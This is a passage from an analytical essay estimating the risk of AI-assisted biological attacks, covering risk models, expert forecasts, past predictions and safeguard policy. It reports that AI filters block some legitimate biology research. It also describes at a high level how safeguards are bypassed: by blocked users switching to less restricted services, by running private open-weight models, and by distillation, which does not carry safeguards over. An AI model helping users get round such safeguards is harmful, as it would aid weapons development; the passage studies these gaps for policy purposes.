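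The predictions deserve less weight because the press accounts of the two speeches mention no biological case, and British intelligence wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. McCallum seems aware of the risk of exaggeration. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, quotes him as saying that assessments from the new AI Threat Assessment Centre will "separate the bluster from the realities". He added that after 30 years of judging threats he was "not easy to alarm". His record is a reason to take the warning seriously, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

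### The prevention problem

McCallum's warning about less sophisticated attackers would apply only if governments failed to set effective guardrails. If they succeed and no attack follows, many people will conclude that the danger was never real. This prevention problem arises because an averted threat can leave the same historical record as one that never existed.

At least three kinds of protection could be helping to prevent attacks. First, AI companies block dangerous requests and monitor accounts. Anthropic's risk report, for example, lists real-time filters, later review of activity, access controls and a team that investigates misuse. Second, companies that make synthetic DNA can check customers and their orders, as British guidance has recommended since October 2024. The guidance is voluntary, EconoTimes reports, though the government says it could make screening mandatory. Third,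 police and intelligence agencies can arrest people before they attack.

Four years without an AI-assisted biological attack are no argument for removing safeguards, because some safeguards were in place throughout and may have prevented one. Measles in England and Wales shows how harm can increase when people stop using a safeguard. Confirmed cases had fallen to 56 in 1998, but rose to more than 1,300 in 2008 after a scare about the vaccine led fewer parents to use it.

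Sceptics can reply that this reasoning could excuse any failed prediction, since a precaution against a nonexistent threat would also appear to work. The Year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the date, and very little went wrong. Many engineers credit the repairs, while critics point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

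These disputes depend on comparing times or places that have more protection with those that have less. Researchers could make similar comparisons for biological attacks. If DNA screening prevents attacks, serious attempts to obtain dangerous material should be more common, or get further, where suppliers do not screen. If AI safeguards prevent attacks, people whom one company blocks should sometimes try a less restricted service, as happened in the first of Anthropic's five cases.

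Prevention also tends to leave traces, such as blocked requests, refused orders and arrests. Suppose tests show that a screening system catches nine out of ten dangerous orders, but it has not caught a real one in ten years. By the rule of three, there were probably no more than 3.3 such orders (3 divided by 0.9), of which about 0.3 would have got through. It would then be wrong to credit the system with stopping dozens of attackers. If it had caught 45 people whose intentions the police later confirmed, the case that prevention worked would be very strong.

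People who expect safeguards to work should also predict what they will see, such as how many serious attempts a filter will block in a year. They deserve less credit if they attribute the absence of attacks to prevention only after a forecast has failed.

On the evidence so far, company safeguards are probably not the main reason there have been no attacks. Anthropic first put strict biological filters on a model only in May 2025, and most AI users in the trial of computer-based biology tasks reported no difficulty with safeguards. Weak models and the difficulty of laboratory work better explain the early years. Policing is also a more plausible explanation than safeguards, because there is a record of arrests, including the Cologne ricin plotter's in 2018. MI5's cases of would-be attackers also show that the police and security services catch people, although none of the accounts connects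 these people with biology.

The absence of attacks does not show that safeguards are useless now. Models have become much more capable since the early years, so a filter that had little to prevent in 2023 may have much more to prevent today. A safeguard can also be worth having even if no one ever attempts an attack. But safeguards have drawbacks too. Anthropic says that its recent models restrict a wide range of biological questions with both beneficial and harmful uses, which must obstruct some legitimate scientists. A critic could make a good case against a particular filter by showing that it fails in tests or blocks far more medical work than harmful work, but the absence of attacks would add almost nothing to that case.

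### Models that companies cannot monitor

Company safeguards work best when the company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it privately. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but cannot see later conversations, ban a user or alert the police. Whoever runs the model can also alter it. In Doha, Metreweli made a similar point about borders, saying that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

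Anthropic's weapons cases show how much a company can miss. A Chinese military researcher was running a private model alongside Claude, and the group in Yemen had built simulation software that did not depend on Claude. Banning their accounts could not remove what they had on their own machines. An amateur who feared discovery would have reason to use a private model from the start, so company records could contain no such person even if several existed.

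Developers can also copy some abilities of the most capable protected models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these claims because it competes with the companies it accuses, but the technical concern does not depend on which company copied which model.

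Open-weight models could eventually help show whether company safeguards prevent attacks. If the safeguards are holding back many would-be attackers, biological plots should become more common as open-weight models become as capable as protected ones. If plots do not increase, either the safeguards were preventing very little or the other barriers were enough on their own.

It would take years to tell whether the number of plots had risen, because a single year has too few known plots to settle much and some become public long after the event. If the number did rise, governments could still tighten DNA screening and policing, but nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded or add company monitoring to them.

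## Risk models and expert forecasts

Governments and AI companies have to choose safeguards before anyone can count enough plots to see a trend. They can estimate the risk sooner by splitting an attack into stages and multiplying the probabilities of success at each one, or by asking specialists and experienced forecasters. Under both methods, the estimated yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is well below 1% at present, but several times higher if AI becomes good at teaching laboratory work.

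### Six factors multiplied together

Righetti used the first method. His model of epidemic attacks by lone actors is a single multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

"People" means everyone in the world who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, allowing for how soon most people give up. Operational success is the share of those who would also succeed in real conditions, where they would have to do things like get materials and avoid the police. Intent is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year, and the earlier comparison with pilot suicides and vehicle attacks used these rates. The last two factors are the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people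 and the average death toll if it does.

The table gives his central values for three groups. Figures in brackets apply if AI passes two tests described below.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% (40%) | 1% (11%) | 0.1% (1%) |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
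| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic attack | 0.12% (0.24%) | 0.04% (0.87%) | 0.01% (0.26%) |

Of the 150,000 biologists, 20% (30,000) could make a virus, and 67% of those (about 20,000) could also manage the practical side. If 0.3 per million of them released a virus each year, there would be one release about every 165 years. One release in five would become an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from this group is 0.12%. Adding the other two groups raises it to 0.17%, or one epidemic attack in nearly 600 years.

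Righetti's summary table labels the operational figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but his main text makes clear that they are success rates. Taken literally, the label would mean that the police stop experts twice as often as amateurs. A reader who believed it would get nearly the same present estimate, but would calculate a risk of 2.4% with AI instead of 1.4%.

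His published results are slightly lower than those in the table, at 0.15% today and 1.05% with AI. This is partly because his main text mostly uses an operational success rate of 26% rather than 33% for people without a biology PhD, which lowers the totals to 0.16% and 1.14%. The rest of the gap comes from rounding and from his method. He gave each factor a range, drew values at random 100,000 times and reported the median, which need not equal the product of the central values.

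### Many graduates or a few experts

In the AI scenario, Righetti assumes that a future system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus within three months. In the second, judges chosen by American security agencies rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory, at an average of seven points out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's study. Righetti also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

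He then raises laboratory success in all three groups, by far the most for graduates and the "everyone else" group. He leaves operational success unchanged, although better planning is one of the two tests. At present, only unusually able amateurs would reach the operational stage. With an AI teacher, less able people would reach it too, and he assumes that this would roughly cancel out the help with planning.

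Biology PhDs make up 70% of the risk today. AI doubles the risk from them, but that accounts for only a tenth of the total increase. Science graduates account for about 70% of the increase, because there are 20 million of them and their laboratory success rate rises elevenfold. The extra risk is therefore very sensitive to how well AI teaches beginners, since giving 2 million graduates a new skill matters much more than making 150,000 experts twice as capable.

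In their 2020 article *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether the greater danger came from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. Like Righetti, who cites their work as a basis for his own, they broke an attack into steps from intention to biological event and estimated each one. They compared everyone from amateurs to governments, whereas he considers only individuals and tiny groups, sorted by education, so his estimates cannot show whether individuals are more dangerous than states. Among individuals, his estimates suggest that society should worry more about the few today and more about the many if AI passes both tests.

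Nearly half of the rise comes from an assumption about motives. Righetti doubles the rate of intent among people without a biology PhD, reasoning that more of them would try if they expected to succeed. Without that doubling, the table's total with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. The assumption is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skills could test it.

AI had not passed the laboratory test by mid-2025. In Active Site's trial, AI's effect on the completion rate for the core tasks had a rough 95% interval of −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial was shorter and simpler than the test Righetti had in mind, but it is good evidence that the 1.05% figure applies to a possible future rather than to the summer of 2025. It is unknown whether the models of late 2026 would pass.

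### Why the estimates differ so much

Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% for the present risk and 0.15% to 13% for the risk with AI. The ranges for science graduates show which factors create most of this uncertainty.

| Factor, for science graduates today | Central value | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 20 million | 10–40 million | 4 |
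| Laboratory success | 1% | 0.1–4% | 40 |
| Operational success | 26% | 10–70% | 7 |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 100 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10–40% | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | 100 |

Intent matters most of these for the probability of an attack, and its central values look high, as the comparison with other kinds of violence suggested. Together they imply about 2.6 serious attempts worldwide every year, or 85 over 32 years. START recorded 13 cases of individuals seeking a biological agent other than a toxin in a period of that length. If few attempts stay secret, and the rates for all three groups are too high by the same factor, the risk falls to about 0.03% today and 0.2% with AI.

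Specialists also disagree about how likely a skilled person is to succeed in the laboratory. Righetti cites a 2024 study in which 12 experts put a highly skilled person's chance of success at 55–75%, while the larger survey he drew on implied about 11% for biology PhDs. He chose 20%. If the true figure were 65%, the present risk would be higher, at about 0.44%, but the increase from AI would probably be less than sevenfold because the experts would need less help.

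The 10–40% range for the chance of an epidemic is probably misleadingly narrow. Righetti reached his 20% by multiplying three guesses and rounding up: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose one that could, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. Nobody knows whether any known design could cause an epidemic, but the answer is the same for every attacker. If none could, the chance is close to zero for all of them, and if one could, it is about 40%. The range leaves out the near-zero case, which has a 60% probability on his figures. When he surveyed experts about this, their answers fell into two clusters.

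Righetti reports 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI, but multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year. His figures are medians, whereas expected harm is an average, which a few enormous results raise far above the median. If the simulated results follow the usual skewed curve for quantities multiplied together, his ranges imply averages of roughly 8,000 deaths a year today and 60,000 with AI. A cost-benefit analysis that uses his medians therefore probably underestimates the harm his assumptions imply.

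In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find new viruses. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic attack would rise only a little more, to 1.3%, but that the median death toll would jump to 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be worse.

Changes to several factors also reinforce one another. The yearly toll stayed below 10,000 when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their intent to one per million. Raising both took it above 100,000. A company that tests only whether its model teaches laboratory skills could therefore miss much of the danger if the model also made more people want to try.

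Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the model in spring 2025. The specialists included Rocco Casagrande, who had carried the test tubes to the White House briefing, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote "Phantom menace or looming danger?". The reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% a year and 2,000 expected deaths today, and 0.6% a year and 8,000 expected deaths with AI. These figures are lower than the model's partly because the specialists thought about 350,000 people would be able to make a virus with AI, compared with 981,000 in Righetti's simulations.

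This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which probably drew their answers towards his. Some reviewers also disagreed so strongly that their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap, and a group's medians can look stable despite such disagreement.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group in 2025 without showing them an estimate first. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median of 0.3% among the specialists. Their median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that language models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of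 virologists on a troubleshooting test.

The fivefold rise is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two are not independent, because he used the same survey to help choose his values. They also cover different events, since the institute's question had a death threshold ten times as high as the one in his definition of an epidemic but was not limited to lone actors.

The specialists expected the abilities in question to appear in 2030 at the earliest. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the survey, reported that models already had some of them. This does not mean that the risk had reached 1.5%, because the specialists were asked about several abilities together. They had also presumably treated a high test score as a sign that a model could help someone in a laboratory, and Active Site's results suggest that the connection is weaker than they thought.

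The Forecasting Research Institute measured how those results changed people's forecasts. Before the trial ended, it asked 77 specialists and superforecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, was in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the group said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

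Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing that AI had not helped novices finish the tasks. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These modest changes make sense, because how well novices do in a laboratory is only one of the factors that determine the risk. The group's answers also moved closer together, but people had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and either could have caused this.

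The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at about 7%, AI would add only about four points in 2030, less than the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. But forecasters have been wrong in both directions. They expected AI to help novices much more than it did in 2025, and the specialists in the earlier survey expected important test results at least five years later than they came.

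### A risk assessment in words

AI companies also assess this threat, usually without giving a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered whether individuals or small groups with few resources might use the company's models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of better-resourced groups obtaining new weapons, which might do far more damage than COVID-19, as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

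Anthropic probably gave new weapons the higher rating, even though they are harder to make, because of how it assesses threats. For each one, it considers what its models can do, what its safeguards prevent and how much risk remains. Its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, but strict filters, monitoring and checks on users covered known weapons. For new weapons, the company relied mainly on its judgement that the model was not yet capable enough to help, and it listed the filters as a measure it might add.

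Anthropic therefore rated the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas Righetti estimated the risk before any new safeguards, so "very low" and 1% a year could both be right. The company also distinguishes between the risk that its own models add to everyone else's and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. This distinction is useful because, when several companies offer the same help, each can truthfully say that it adds little.

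However, the ratings are hard to check. One reader might take "very low but not negligible" to mean one in 10,000 and another one in 100, and no outcome in the next few years would prove either wrong. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and concluded that continuing to develop them was worthwhile for society. The rating predates the much stronger Opus 5, which people were using within months.

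### Forecasts that have already come due

Some forecasts of biological attacks covered periods that have now ended. Senator Richard Lugar's survey of June 2005, whose five-year forecast was discussed earlier, also asked its 85 experts about the next ten years. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university laboratory that does research for the American government, their average estimates were 32.6% for a biological attack, 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 40% for a radiological one and 30.5% for a chemical one. The laboratory quotes a passage that describes these as attacks on the United States, but the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) shows that the survey asked about targets anywhere in the world.

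No major biological, nuclear or radiological attack took place by June 2015. The chemical forecast is harder to judge, because a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, during Syria's civil war. The survey's average five-year forecast for a radiological attack was 27.1%, so the experts thought it more likely than not that none would happen. Five years without one is therefore consistent with that forecast, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about weapons policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year forecasts to be valid.

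A decade without a biological attack was only about 1.5 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under the experts' forecast. The biological, nuclear and radiological forecasts together are a stronger test. If the three risks were independent, the forecasts implied a 29% chance of avoiding all of them, so the outcome favours a forecast of zero risk by about 3.5 to 1. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this evidence is not overwhelming.

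Official warnings were sometimes bolder. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). In April 2013, someone mailed ricin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody was hurt. Few people would say the commission was warning about an attack like this, although a biological toxin could count as a weapon of mass destruction on a generous reading.

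In a less alarming forecast from 2016, 101 people on the public prediction site Metaculus put the chance that someone would report the theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020 at 15%, and no such theft was reported (*Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in US by 2020*, 2016).

### The bet on a million casualties

The best-known forecast of this kind is a bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" (an attack or an accident) would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings going to charity.

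Rees and Pinker set out their arguments jointly in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued from base rates that any extreme and specific event that has never happened before is unlikely. Like Righetti later, he multiplied the small number of people who want senseless destruction by the fraction with the skill and discipline to achieve it. He also thought public debate rewards pessimists because they seem responsible, while optimists seem naive. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the total risk, and that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

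COVID-19 then killed more than a million people before the deadline. Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, and Pinker had won if it came naturally from an animal. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed that they could not rule out a laboratory accident and postponed the decision.

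In 2022, Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not, according to Ridley in *Wuhan wager*. Weeks before the deadline, Ridley, who believes that the virus did leak, complained that none of the agencies would take a position, which meant that Pinker would win. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) defended the rule because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, but he agreed that winning would not answer the scientific question. Although he was likely to win, he had told Ridley that he now put the chance of a leak at 60%.

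Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. Weissman (2026) disputes the statistical evidence that people first caught it at a market in Wuhan. A leak would have been an accident at a professional institute, so even proof of one would not be evidence about lone attackers or AI, but it would matter a great deal for forecasts that include accidents. One human-caused pandemic in the past fifty years or so would suggest a base rate of about 2% a year, several times the 0.2–0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's groups gave for 2028. Those forecasters either thought a leak unlikely or expected laboratories to be much safer in future.

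The bet also shows how hard it can be to prove where an epidemic came from, since the two bettors could settle it only by agreeing on a rule that both knew might give the wrong answer.

These false alarms are a good reason to discount confident predictions that an attack is imminent, especially from people who study threats for a living, but they are a poor guide to how large the discount should be. The Lugar survey's ten-year figure is equivalent to about 4% a year, and even at that rate there was a 43% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a major biological attack. The record is therefore compatible with the experts' estimates having been right, ten times too high or a thousand times too high. Most of today's forecasters also don't claim that an attack is imminent. Their median estimate is less than a tenth of the survey's yearly rate, though for a differently defined event.

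### From a probability to a decision

A risk of 1.05% a year means about a 10% chance of an epidemic attack within a decade, up from 1.5% at the present rate. Righetti compares the increase with the "severe harm" level in OpenAI's safety framework. His AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or an annual cost of about $105 billion at $8.75 million per life, a figure the American government uses to value safety measures.

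In his summary, Righetti puts OpenAI's threshold at $100 billion, which the estimated cost of $105 billion would narrowly exceed. He later quotes a different definition: death or grave injury for thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The estimated 12,000 deaths meet the first part, but $105 billion falls short of the second. Using averages instead of medians would raise the estimates to about 50,000 extra deaths a year and over $400 billion, which meets both.

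But the definition covers only how bad an outcome is. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm whether its yearly chance was 1% or one in a million. OpenAI can therefore use the threshold to choose which dangers to examine, but it still has to decide what probability it will accept. Britain's National Risk Register, which ranks risks by both likelihood and impact, is a more suitable framework for the estimate. Righetti concludes that the AI scenario calls for targeted safeguards, and that preventing even tens of thousands of expected deaths has to compete for money with work on natural pandemics and other health problems.

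Critics object that numbers this small are too uncertain to guide policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Righetti cites, made a general version of this argument in 2024 about forecasts of human extinction from AI. They argued that nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events that almost never happen, and that a precise-looking percentage can give a guess more authority than it deserves. Experience with nuclear terrorism supports them, since Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, as Righetti points out. In the Lugar survey, most of the experts put the chance of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%. The top of that range would justify five times as much spending on defence as the bottom, according to a passage that Johns Hopkins APL quotes.

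The objection is strong against treating 1.05% as a measurement, but weaker against using the estimate to find out which decisions depend on it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, including the value of the research it obstructs, and prevents a tenth of the added deaths. On Righetti's figures it saves about $10.5 billion a year, so it is worth having unless his estimate of the added risk is more than about ten times too high. A critic who thinks the estimate is five times too high should still support the safeguard. Justifying one that cost $50 billion a year would take far better evidence.

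Refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem either, because a company that releases a model without safeguards has in effect decided that the added risk is small enough. The comparison between the risk today and the risk with AI is somewhat firmer than either number alone, because many of the same unknowns affect both. If would-be attackers are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both risks are ten times lower and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. AI could therefore raise the risk even if the true figure with AI is at the bottom of its range, 0.15%, which is the same as the middle of the range today.

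The surveys give some indication of which safeguards might be worth funding. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, specialists lowered their risk forecasts almost to the level without the new AI abilities when they assumed both mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. This is a judgement about measures that nobody has tested against real attackers, and open-weight models would weaken the safeguards on AI models.

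Faster vaccines and better outbreak detection would help against an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural pandemic, so a government can justify much of their cost without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic. Rees and Pinker, who had bet against each other on the risk of a biological disaster, agreed that the world had been underprepared for COVID-19 wherever it came from.
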